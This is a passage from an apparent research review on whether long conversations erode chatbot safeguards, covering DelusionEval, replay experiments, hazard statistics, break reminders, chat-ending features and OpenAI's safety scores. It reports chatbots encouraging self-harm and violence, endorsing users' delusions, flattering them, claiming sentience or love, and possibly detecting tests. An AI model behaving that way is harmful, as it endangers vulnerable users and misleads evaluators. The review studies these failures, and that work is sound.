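Two of the researchers read every user message that Gemini had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 about harming others. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% it encouraged or assisted self-harm. It did worse with the violent messages, discouraging violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper puts the share of cases where it encouraged violence at 33.3% in one passage and 17% in another.

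The percentages for harmful replies are uncertain. Human raters checked ten labels for replies that assist self-harm and ten for violence, and confirmed only three of each. But some of the failures are clear. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill its employees. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her at his side.

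These percentages combine messages from early and late in conversations. They show that the safeguards were unreliable for these 19 people, but not that the safeguards weakened as conversations got longer, which OpenAI said can happen with ChatGPT.

### Which side drives the other

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 19 people's logs to study who influences whom. A chatbot might only echo a delusion that the user would have developed anyway, much as radio and television have given people material for delusions without necessarily causing them. If so, the chatbot's messages shouldn't help predict the user's later ones.

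In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades over time. After *t* turns, its remaining strength is

*β* × e^(−*λt*),

where *β* is the initial strength and *λ* is the rate of fading. The strengths are in log-odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The last column of the table shows the typical effect of all the earlier messages combined.

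| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Typical effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot at first, but the effect is almost gone after five turns. A delusional message from the chatbot still raises the odds of another from the chatbot by 38% at that point. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after someone else has started it. They conclude that the chatbot's consistency with itself did more to sustain delusions than its agreement with the user, although public discussion has focused on the agreement.

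The model fitted the logs significantly better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. But with about 390,000 messages, even a slight improvement counts as statistically significant, and the standard measure of fit improved by only about 1%. Mehta and colleagues caution that they found a temporal pattern, not proof of cause. Testing for cause by trying to make people delusional would be unethical.

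The evidence for the flywheel has two further weaknesses. If a conversation stays on a delusional subject for twenty turns, the chatbot's messages will resemble one another whether or not each influences the next. The program that labelled each message also received the three before it, which may have made neighbouring messages look more alike than they were.

An experiment in another setting does support this explanation, though. When Robinette and colleagues inserted a single rule-breaking reply into a conversation where the model had been following the rule, it broke the rule more often afterwards. Researchers could run a similar test on delusions by rewriting a chatbot's early agreement as polite doubt, keeping the user's messages unchanged, and checking the chatbot's later replies. *DelusionEval* already replays parts of real logs, so such a test should be feasible.

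### Loops without delusions

Mutual reinforcement could also explain some failures that involve no delusion, such as the earlier example of the man who stops taking his heart tablets. By turn 120 the chatbot has spent a long time agreeing with him about trusting one's own body, so congratulating him is consistent with everything it has written since turn 3. This could happen even if the operator's instructions still had their full effect and the chatbot hadn't become a different character.

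This explanation also fits the "spiritual bliss" conversations between copies of Claude, which are hard to attribute to a change of character. If each copy answers warmth with slightly more warmth, a polite exchange of thanks can become ecstatic even though no single reply is unusual for an agreeable chatbot.

This explanation fits less well with the Avatar argument, in which Bing Chat resisted the user. Consistency with its own earlier replies could explain why Bing Chat stuck to the wrong year, but not why it became ruder. Models also don't always stay consistent, as the fading sarcasm in Reani and colleagues' experiment showed. A chatbot may be more likely to stay consistent with earlier replies that match habits it learned in training, such as agreeing with users, than with replies that don't, such as insults.

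## Does length itself cause the failures, or only accompany them?

A sceptic can accept that all the failures described so far happen but doubt that length causes them. Perhaps long conversations go badly because of who has them and what they talk about, and the chatbot itself is no worse at turn 400 than at turn 4.

### The case against length

People in crisis tend to have longer conversations. Someone who can't sleep and has nobody else to talk to may stay until morning, much longer than someone who wants a pasta recipe. Harmful replies would therefore be more common in long conversations even if length had no effect on how the chatbot answered. OpenAI applied this argument to one user in the Raine case, saying in its defence that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.

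Chat logs alone can't rule out that length only accompanies the failures. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* links romantic declarations and chatbots' claims to be sentient to longer conversations, but people who fall in love with a chatbot would keep talking to it even if its behavior never changed.

More turns also give a chatbot more chances to fail, as in the earlier example of a constant 0.1% risk per reply. If the risk is *p* per turn, the chance of at least one failure in *n* turns is

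1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At 0.1%, this comes to 1% over 10 turns and 39% over 500.

A failure rate that rises with the turn number wouldn't prove that length causes the failures. Suppose 900 people ask a chatbot ordinary questions, with a 0.01% risk of a harmful reply per turn, and leave after 10 turns. Another 100 people are in distress, with a 1% risk per turn, and stay for 200. At turn 5 the average risk is about 0.11%. At turn 100 it is 1%, because only the distressed users are left. The rate of harmful replies has risen about ninefold, although no individual user's risk has changed.

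### What would count as a rising risk

To test whether length itself causes failures, researchers need to measure the hazard, which is the chance that a conversation with no failure so far will fail on its next turn. If 2,000 conversations reach turn 300 without a harmful reply and two of them fail there, the hazard at turn 300 is 0.1%. To show that length raises the hazard, researchers must compare similar users sending similar messages at different turns. They must also stop following a conversation after its first failure, because a model may copy its own bad reply. Salmani and Lewis continued their conversations after a failure.

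The Weibull model, a common formula for hazard, makes the risk of failure at turn *t* proportional to *t*^(*k* − 1). The risk is constant if *k* is 1, as the sceptic expects, and falls if *k* is below 1. If *k* is 1.5, the risk at turn 400 is ten times the risk at turn 4.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applied this kind of analysis to conversations that attacked a model's answers, and measured how long the model lasted before its first inconsistent answer. Abrupt shifts in the conversation raised the risk of inconsistency the most, while models tended to stay consistent when the topic changed gradually. This fits poorly with the idea that failures build up gradually, but consistency under attack is different from how a chatbot treats a suicidal user.

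Measuring how the risk of a rare failure changes with length requires an enormous number of conversations. If the risk at turn 10 is 0.1%, 10,000 replies at that turn would contain about ten failures. If the risk doubles by turn 500, 10,000 replies there would contain about twenty, and chance could still plausibly explain the difference. Only the companies have that many long conversations. Outside researchers have instead used situations in which models fail often, and changed the history while keeping the user's latest message the same. This answers the sceptic's objection that people who have long conversations may differ from those who have short ones, because the user is the same each time.

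### DelusionEval

The most realistic test of this kind is *DelusionEval*, which Jared Moore and a larger team built from the logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The team cut the transcripts into stretches of up to 20 messages and kept 589, containing 12,591 messages. Each of these clearly showed at least one of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, declaring love or discouraging self-harm.

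For every user message in a stretch, the tested model reads the original transcript up to that point and writes one reply. GPT-5.1 scores the reply and the software then discards it, so the transcript before the next user message contains only what the original chatbot wrote in its place. In earlier checks on these behaviours, GPT-5.1's labels matched those of most human raters about 80% of the time.

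To study the effect of length, the team put earlier messages from the same conversation in front of each stretch, but only for GPT-5.4. The model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with no extra messages and 41.1% of the time with 350. Those 350 messages amount to about 175 turns and, if they were as long as the messages in the stretches, about 66,000 tokens.

The extra messages also contained more bad behaviour by the original chatbot, which GPT-5.4 might simply have copied. The team therefore fitted a regression with two inputs:

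chance of the behaviour = *α* + *β* × (extra messages / 100) + *γ* × (share of the chatbot's earlier replies with that behaviour / 0.1).

Take two histories in which the chatbot declared love in 20% of its replies, one of them 100 messages longer than the other. *β* is the difference that the extra 100 messages make. The estimates, in percentage points, were:

| Type of behaviour | Effect of 100 extra messages |
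|---|---|
| Claiming affection, romance or a unique bond | About +6 |
| Delusional replies, including claims of sentience | About +4 |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | About −4 |
| Sycophancy | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Helping with self-harm or violence | Indistinguishable from zero |

GPT-5.4 almost never helped with self-harm or violence in the main test, so there was little for the extra messages to change. It is more surprising that a longer history had no clear effect on sycophancy overall, since GPT-5.4 already affirmed users in 62% of its replies in the stretches chosen for that behaviour.

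*DelusionEval* is good evidence that a conversation's past can make a chatbot less safe. The user and the latest messages were the same, so the extra history would have made no difference if the sceptic were entirely right. The evidence about length is weaker, for two reasons.

The extra messages came from the same person's conversation and probably contained more of the same beliefs, affection and despair. The regression adjusts for how often the chatbot had shown the behaviour, but not for what the user had written.

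The selection problem also applies here to a small extent. The 30.0% covers all stretches, while the 41.1% covers only those with 350 messages before them, so some of the 11-point difference may come from comparing different stretches. The team made like-for-like versions of two other comparisons, on delusional replies and on discouraging violence, but not of the self-harm figure, and all 40 of its stretches come from six people.

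The word "failure" also needs care, because the team scored the reply to every user message in a self-harm stretch, even messages about something else. A model that urged someone to call a crisis line and did not repeat the advice three messages later would count as failing.

### Differences between models

The team ran the standard test, with at most 20 messages of history, on models from several companies. The table shows how often some of these models displayed three of the behaviours, as a percentage of replies in the stretches of conversation chosen for each behaviour.

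| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 5.7 |
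| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4 | 26.7 | 14.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 37.4 |
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 |

The team advises against comparing models from different companies, because the models came out at different times. Within a family, newer or larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on delusions, and GPT-5.4 did far better than both. The large Qwen model endorsed delusions about twice as often as the small one, but it also discouraged self-harm more often. Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely than the smaller Haiku 4.5 to claim affection or a special bond. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering made no clear difference.

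The effect of length looks modest compared with the gaps between models. After the same short history, GPT-4o endorsed delusions about thirty times as often as GPT-5.4, whereas 100 extra messages raised GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour by about four points. But GPT-5.4 was among the safest models in the test, and nobody has measured how much a longer history would change the others.

### Why GPT-4o was milder the second time

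GPT-4o had written about 64% of the original chatbot messages in these stretches. When the team ran it again, it gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, and sycophantic ones 35.5% of the time, compared with 62.2%.

Much of this is regression to the mean. Suppose a chatbot endorses delusions in half its replies overall, but the rate varies by chance between stretches of conversation. A researcher who keeps only the stretches where the rate was 90%, then runs the same chatbot again, should expect a rate closer to half. The team had deliberately picked stretches where the target behaviour was frequent, and says it expected the gap.

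The conditions also differed. The original users talked to a product with its own system prompt and, in some cases, memories of other chats. The test used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which predates the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The original chatbot also had more than the last 20 messages in its context, so length itself might account for part of the gap. Running GPT-4o with the 350 earlier messages would help test this.

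This makes the original transcripts a poor baseline for measuring progress. Every model in the test, including the rerun GPT-4o, gave fewer delusional replies than those transcripts contain. The drop from 50.3% for the rerun GPT-4o to 15.6% for GPT-5.4 is much better evidence of improvement.

### One conversation, five models

A longer conversation does not always make a chatbot behave worse. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave five models the same delusional conversation and found that two of them became safer as it got longer.

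One of the researchers wrote the user's side, playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-5 replied in the ordinary ChatGPT app. By the end it had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence. The transcript is about 30,000 tokens long and has 116 turns, though the paper seems to count each message as a turn.

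The researchers then sent each model a new message from Lee, with none of this conversation before it, with the first 50 turns or with all 116. Twelve messages appeared at all three lengths. In one, Lee wants to stop taking his psychiatric medication, and in another he wants help to cut off his family. People with psychology training rated the replies from 0 to 3 on eight behaviours. Four behaviours, including accepting the delusion and adding to it, made up a risk score. The other four, including challenging the delusion and suggesting outside help, made up a safety score. The raters did not know which model had written each reply.

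| Model | Risk as history grew | Safety as history grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rose from 0.77 to 2.12 | Fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Rose from 0.90 to 2.08 | No clear change |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | High from the start (1.65), no clear change | No clear change |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Fell from 0.33 to 0.04 by turn 50 | Rose from 1.71 to 2.71 by turn 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low throughout, no clear change | Rose from 1.96 to 2.79 by turn 50, then 2.47 |

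With no earlier conversation, GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness. After 116 turns, it described itself as "an emergent mind". GPT-5.2 instead became more cautious. With no earlier conversation, it rejected the simulation theory when Lee asked for experiments to test it, but suggested some tests of perception. After 50 turns, it refused and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed in a way that could put him at risk.

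A longer history could help a model because it gives more evidence about the user. A single message about living in a simulation could come from a philosophy student or a novelist, but fifty turns about glitches, isolation and low mood make it much clearer that the writer is unwell. Although a longer history also gives a model more to copy, Nicholls and colleagues conclude that the safer models used it as evidence.

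The safer models also made mistakes. After the full history, Claude warned Lee against recruiting followers, but it declined to deny his awakening and told him that their log and their "resonance" were real. All five models, including the riskier ones, advised Lee to consult a prescriber before stopping his medication, which suggests that a familiar, well-trained warning can persist through a long delusional conversation.

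The numbers are rough, because each model answered each message only once at each length. The full-history averages also seem to include three extra messages that the researchers used only at that length, since the paper's overall averages don't otherwise add up. One of these messages hints at suicide, so GPT-4o's rise to 2.12 may partly reflect harder messages. But the significance tests used only the twelve shared messages, and GPT-4o still clearly got worse on those.

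*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the experiment for testing only five models and for using a conversation whose writer improvised in response to the chatbot. Improvising makes the conversation harder to reproduce, but it doesn't weaken the comparison between models, because they all received the same text.

The larger difficulty is that Lee's conversation got stranger as it got longer. Nicholls and colleagues say that length alone can't explain their results, and that an equally long but unremarkable conversation would probably not do the same harm. They think the riskier models needed both an established delusion and enough text for it to take hold, but the experiment doesn't show that the conversation had to be long. Ten intense turns in which the chatbot calls itself Anima and declares Lee an administrator of reality might have affected GPT-4o as much as all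 116 turns did.

### What replay tests leave out

In both of these replay tests, each model continues a conversation it didn't have. A model that would have questioned Lee's theory at turn 3 might never have reached turn 116, so a replay can make it look more dangerous than it is. A replay can also make a model look safer than it is, because its mistakes can't build on one another. Grok sometimes went further into Lee's delusion than the transcript did, but Lee couldn't respond.

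The replies borrowed from GPT-5 may change the result. Claude apologised to Lee for mistakes that GPT-5 had made, but this doesn't show how Claude behaves after a hundred turns of its own. The apology might reassure a real user who had been moved to a safer model mid-conversation, as happens when companies update their chatbots.

Neither test used the products that people use. Researchers usually reach models through a developer interface, without the app's system prompt, memory or filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the developer interface with the app in 20-turn conversations. Nicholls and colleagues report that it found differences, and that one model's safety behaviour reversed when the researchers retested it two months later. The *DelusionEval* team also had to replace real names with invented ones, sometimes with professional titles, and the invented names could have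 allowed a model to detect that it was being tested.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) compromises by fixing the user's messages but letting the model write all its own replies over 25 turns. This works because most messages are about everyday tasks, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and would make sense after almost any answer. The first author checked 30 conversations and found only mild inconsistencies. The method would suit Lee's conversation less well, because his messages depend on what the chatbot just told him.

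### How much the latest message explains

The Assistant Axis experiment seems to support the sceptic. Lu and colleagues turned each of 15,000 user messages from their simulated conversations into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these to predict how close the model's next reply would be to its usual assistant character. The latest message alone predicted 53–77% of the variation in this closeness, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

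If the latest message largely determines the model's position, the number of turns should hardly matter. A painful disclosure could push the model away from the Assistant at turn 1, and a request for a checklist could bring it back at turn 100.

The low figure for movement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would be lower than the figure for position even if the model's position depended only on the latest message. In that case, a user who wrote about grief at turns 7 and 8 would get a reply far from the Assistant both times. The turn-8 message would predict the position well, but the model would not have moved. Even if successive messages had nothing in common, the latest one could predict only half as much of the variation in movement as in position, because movement also depends on the message before. Real messages resemble the ones before them, which lowers the figure further.

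The high figure doesn't rule out an effect of length either. As Lu and colleagues point out, the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far. People rarely demand that a chatbot stop hiding its feelings until several turns in, so a regression on the message also attributes to the message the effects of the turns that led up to it. Between 23% and 47% of the variation remains unexplained, and the conversations had at most 15 turns, so an effect that builds up over hundreds of turns would not show. Adding the turn number to the regression would have directly tested for an effect of length within those 15 turns.

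*DelusionEval* kept the latest messages the same, and GPT-5.4's replies still changed when it had more conversation history. The latest message may explain most of the difference between a chat about code and one about grief, but the history still affects how the model answers a particular message about grief.

### Changing the length without the content

A few experiments separate length from content, though most use tasks with right answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used Laban and Hayashi's tasks, in which the user reveals a problem piece by piece. In finished conversations, they kept the user's messages but replaced every earlier chatbot reply with the word "Acknowledged", then had the model write its final answer again. In another version, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply.

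In the 264 conversations where both short and long replacements for the chatbot's earlier replies were tested, the short ones raised scores by an average of 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the long ones by 0.068. The number of turns and the user's messages stayed the same, so the improvement came from removing what the chatbot had written, and the amount of text made almost no difference. Across all 2,973 conversations, the short replacements raised scores by only 0.027, so the chatbot's earlier replies were not the main problem in most of them. These conversations were short, though, and a page of "Acknowledged" may be easier to ignore than a page of real conversation.

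Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, instead added turns, asking three small models 999 yes-or-no questions either immediately or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 turns of filler. When the filler was procedural and unrelated to the question, all three models became more accurate as it got longer. For one of them, Qwen2.5, a little procedural filler lowered accuracy compared with no filler, but 20 turns raised it. Accuracy fell with length only when the filler pushed the model towards the wrong answer, and then only for Qwen2.5, which also became less likely to say that it didn't know.

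*Lost in Delusion* (2026) instead varies the content, using pairs of otherwise matched conversations. The user becomes increasingly distressed in both, but is delusional in only one. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B stepped in more often when the user was delusional. Three smaller open models stepped in less often, even though they could recognise the distress when asked directly. As in Nicholls and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of content made some models more careful and others less careful.

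### The missing experiment

These studies differ in what they change and what they keep the same:

| Study | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| *DelusionEval* | Turns, tokens and content together | The latest messages |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Turns, tokens and content together | The latest message; the history each model reads |
| Lu and colleagues (regression) | Nothing on purpose, apart from the subject | Nothing |
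| Li and colleagues | The chatbot's earlier replies; separately, tokens | Turns and user messages |
| Neergaard and colleagues | Turns and tokens together; separately, content | The final question |
| *Lost in Delusion* | Content | Matched conversations with rising distress |
| *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* | Whether warning signs come together or spread out | Turns and the warning signs themselves |

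None of these studies tests whether a long, ordinary conversation weakens a safeguard. Those that test safeguards add troubling content along with length, and those that add neutral text measure accuracy instead.

Researchers could fill the gap with an experiment based on the man who has stopped taking his heart tablets. They would send the chatbot the same message from him after 10, 100 or 1,000 turns. Half the histories would be about gardening, and half about trusting one's own body instead of doctors. To separate the effect of turns from that of tokens, some histories would have 100 turns of 400 tokens and others 1,000 turns of 40, for a total of 40,000 tokens each.

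If length itself does the damage, the chatbot should congratulate him more often after 1,000 turns about gardening than after 10. If content does the damage, gardening should be harmless at any length, and ten turns about distrusting doctors might be enough to cause the failure. Length and content might also work together, so that extra turns add to the danger only when they are about something like distrusting doctors. The results with neutral text give little reason to expect more harm from more gardening, at least over short lengths, but nobody has tested this at 1,000 turns.

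The experiment would need many more replies than Nicholls and colleagues collected. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 15% one takes roughly 700 replies in each condition, and they had twelve for each model at each length. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since all 28 of *DelusionEval*'s runs with GPT-5.4 cost about $1,850, including the scoring.

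## Do shorter conversations or better-trained assistants solve the problem?

Microsoft dealt with Bing Chat's hostile conversations by ending every session after five turns. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tried gentler interruptions, and have also trained their models to behave better without them. Which approach works depends partly on what causes the bad behavior. Clearing the conversation should help if the accumulated text is the cause. But if the chatbot agrees too readily from the start, as ChatGPT seems to have done with Allan Brooks, it will still do so in a new chat.

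### Reminders to take a break

By October 2025, OpenAI had added gentle reminders to take breaks during long ChatGPT sessions, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Parents can also set "quiet hours" when their child can't use ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI*, 2025). The version for teenagers, which OpenAI announced in August 2026, also has break reminders, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI boosts mental health safeguards for teens*.

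Some governments have adopted or proposed rules based on how long people use a chatbot. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, sets the same interval and also covers adults, but it only requires telling users that they aren't talking to a person. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed prompting users of any age to pause after two hours of continuous use.

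With a reminder every three hours, Kevin Roose would have seen none during his two-hour conversation with Bing Chat. Brooks, who spent about 14 hours a day on ChatGPT, would have seen about four a day. Adam Raine averaged 3.7 hours a day in March 2025, so on an average day he would have seen at most one, and none if he spread the time over several sittings.

Three hours is also late compared with the failures researchers have measured. At one turn every two minutes, three hours allows 90 turns, whereas most of the decline in Salmani and Lewis's experiment had happened by the sixth reply. Their simulated users were trying to get harmful answers, so a chatbot might behave well for longer in an ordinary conversation.

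The better argument for reminders is that a user who stops to sleep, or to talk to a sceptical friend, may come back less convinced even though the transcript hasn't changed. But pop-ups are easy to dismiss, and OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how many people stop when they see one. The company could find out by randomly varying the time between reminders for different users and comparing how long they carry on.

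### Ending the chat

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a chat as a last resort when a user was persistently abusive or kept asking for harmful content. Anthropic did this mainly in case the models have interests that such conversations might harm. The user can open a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic told Claude not to end a chat if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

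OpenAI's feature, announced on 30 October 2026, will instead let ChatGPT automatically end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence or on badly hurting someone (Constantin, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, 2026). After several such chats, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The feature covers adults as well as teenagers (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026).

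So OpenAI and Anthropic may treat the same person in opposite ways. If a man writes for an hour about killing his former manager, ChatGPT may end the chat, while Anthropic instructs Claude to stay in the conversation.

There are good arguments for both shorter conversations and better-trained assistants. In the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, chatbots rarely discouraged violence and sometimes encouraged it. Ending the conversation would stop that encouragement. OpenAI also has people who can take over. It says trained staff review flagged accounts in context, can ban the user, and notify the police if the risk to others is imminent and credible. Constantin reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026.

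But the man may have nobody else to talk to that night, and a chatbot that answers well could calm him down or persuade him to call someone. As announced, OpenAI's feature covers violence towards others but not suicide, where the case for continuing the conversation is even stronger.

### What an interruption costs

How much a user loses by ending a chat early depends on how the chatbot would have behaved next. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations between ChatGPT and a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at turn 4 and then declined. GPT-5 made few suggestions at first and more as the conversation went on, peaking near the end.

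A five-turn cap would have ended GPT-4o's conversation soon after its best moment and GPT-5's before it gave most of its advice. Similarly, in Nicholls and colleagues' experiment with Lee, the safer models became more cautious once they had read more of his conversation. Interruptions are therefore most useful when a chatbot handles long conversations badly, and they could do harm when it handles them well.

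Automatic interruptions will also affect many people who are fine. OpenAI estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 63 people out of 70 and wrongly flag 999. About 94% of the interruptions would therefore go to people who were wrongly flagged, perhaps a novelist or someone who writes excitedly about physics. A gentle reminder would do them little harm, but they could lose a day's work if their account were paused.

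Opening a new chat does not always clear away the old one, because ChatGPT and Claude can carry notes from one conversation to the next, and the form of those notes may matter. *Lost in Delusion* tested four open models set up to summarise the conversation before every reply. Summarising lowered the odds that a model would direct the user to help by 39%, and the models also seemed to confirm delusions more often. The researchers suspect that writing the summary rehearsed the delusion. The models could still read the whole conversation, so this didn't test starting a new chat with notes, but it suggests that an ordinary summary can preserve a delusion.

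### Safety summaries

OpenAI has tried to carry over the warning signs instead. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. Suppose a woman writes on Monday that she has been thinking about ending her life, and on Thursday asks in a new chat how to give away her dog. The second message, read alone, seems to be only about the dog, but with a note from Monday, ChatGPT can ask how she is.

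A separate model, trained to reason about safety, writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the past to include and how long ChatGPT should consider it. In more than 4,000 checks, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT too cautious with someone without good reason. However, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the notes and without them.

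The notes help between chats. For long single chats, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect an early warning sign with a later request. Both measures help when the chatbot overlooks something the user said long ago. They would have helped Brooks less, because he kept asking directly whether his discoveries were real. OpenAI limited the work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it doesn't cover delusions unless they lead to one of these.

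OpenAI reported the results as relative gains. In long single conversations, safe responses increased by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, showed gains of 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases of harm to others.

Without the starting rates, nobody can tell how many failures remain. A rise from 60% safe to 90% is a gain of 50%, and so is a rise from 20% to 30%. The figures do set a limit on how good the models were before, though. If the safe rate rose by half and can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 67% or lower. The same reasoning gives a minimum failure rate for all four tests:

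| Test | Reported gain in safe responses | Failures before the update |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, one long conversation | 50% | At least 33% |
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% | At least 14% |
| Self-harm, across conversations | 39% | At least 28% |
| Harm to others, across conversations | 52% | At least 34% |

This assumes that OpenAI measured the gain in the safe rate itself, which is the natural reading. OpenAI designed the tests to be hard, so failure rates in ordinary use were presumably much lower.

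### Over 95% reliable

The first row of the table is surprising because OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. Both claims can be true. The October test used difficult conversations in which users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. In the May test, models had to recognize danger when an earlier message changed the meaning of a later one. A model could refuse nearly every open request and still miss the danger in a case like that of the woman giving away her dog.

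OpenAI's announcement doesn't define what the 95% measures. If 95% of 40-turn conversations had no unsafe replies, that is a good result for such a hard test. If 95% of replies were safe, and failures were independent of one another, then 87% of 40-turn conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower that number.

OpenAI reported other large gains at the same time. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, its automated graders rated 92% of the new model's replies acceptable, compared with 27% for the August version of GPT-5. For self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of its rules for these subjects had become 65% less common in real use.

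Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, judging that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in the mental health conversations and 52% fewer in those about self-harm. The graders and the clinicians compared the new model with different older ones, so the gap doesn't prove that the graders were too generous. But OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to track its progress, which could make the model better at satisfying the guides than at helping people. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

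ChatGPT has so many users that even a very low failure rate affects many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

### What happened with newer models

The October gains did not all last. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) had introduced separate tests for delusions and mania and for emotional dependence. About two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Instant gave an unacceptable reply in 11.7% of the mental health cases, compared with 5.6% for the October model. These tests are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies by older models, so they measure whether a model can recover from another model's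 mistakes. Early measurements in real use instead showed a slight improvement, but with low statistical confidence.

OpenAI then added conversations in which a language model plays a difficult user and responds to what the chatbot writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that the score is the share of all the chatbot's messages that keep to the rules, whereas the standard tests look only at the last one. The results published in August, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), were:

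| Model | Mental health | Emotional dependence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1% | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The June update greatly reduced the share of messages that broke the rules on self-harm, but the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost over half of that gain. The share tripled from 3.3% in June to 9.9% in August. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but released the model anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users.

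That is somewhat reassuring, but trials of this kind can easily miss a change in something so rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, or 500 in a million. If 1% of the replies to them were bad, a trial of a million messages would contain about five bad replies, and a rise to ten could be due to chance. The product may also be safer than the table suggests, because OpenAI tests the model without the product's filters and other safeguards.

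Comparing these scores with those in other reports would be a mistake, because OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change over time. GPT-5.5 Instant's self-harm score, for example, is 91.3% in the May card and 83.9% in the August one, and GPT-5.3 Instant's fell by even more. The scores also average over whole conversations, so you can't tell from them whether the bad replies came at turn 2 or turn 40, which was the issue in OpenAI's original admission.

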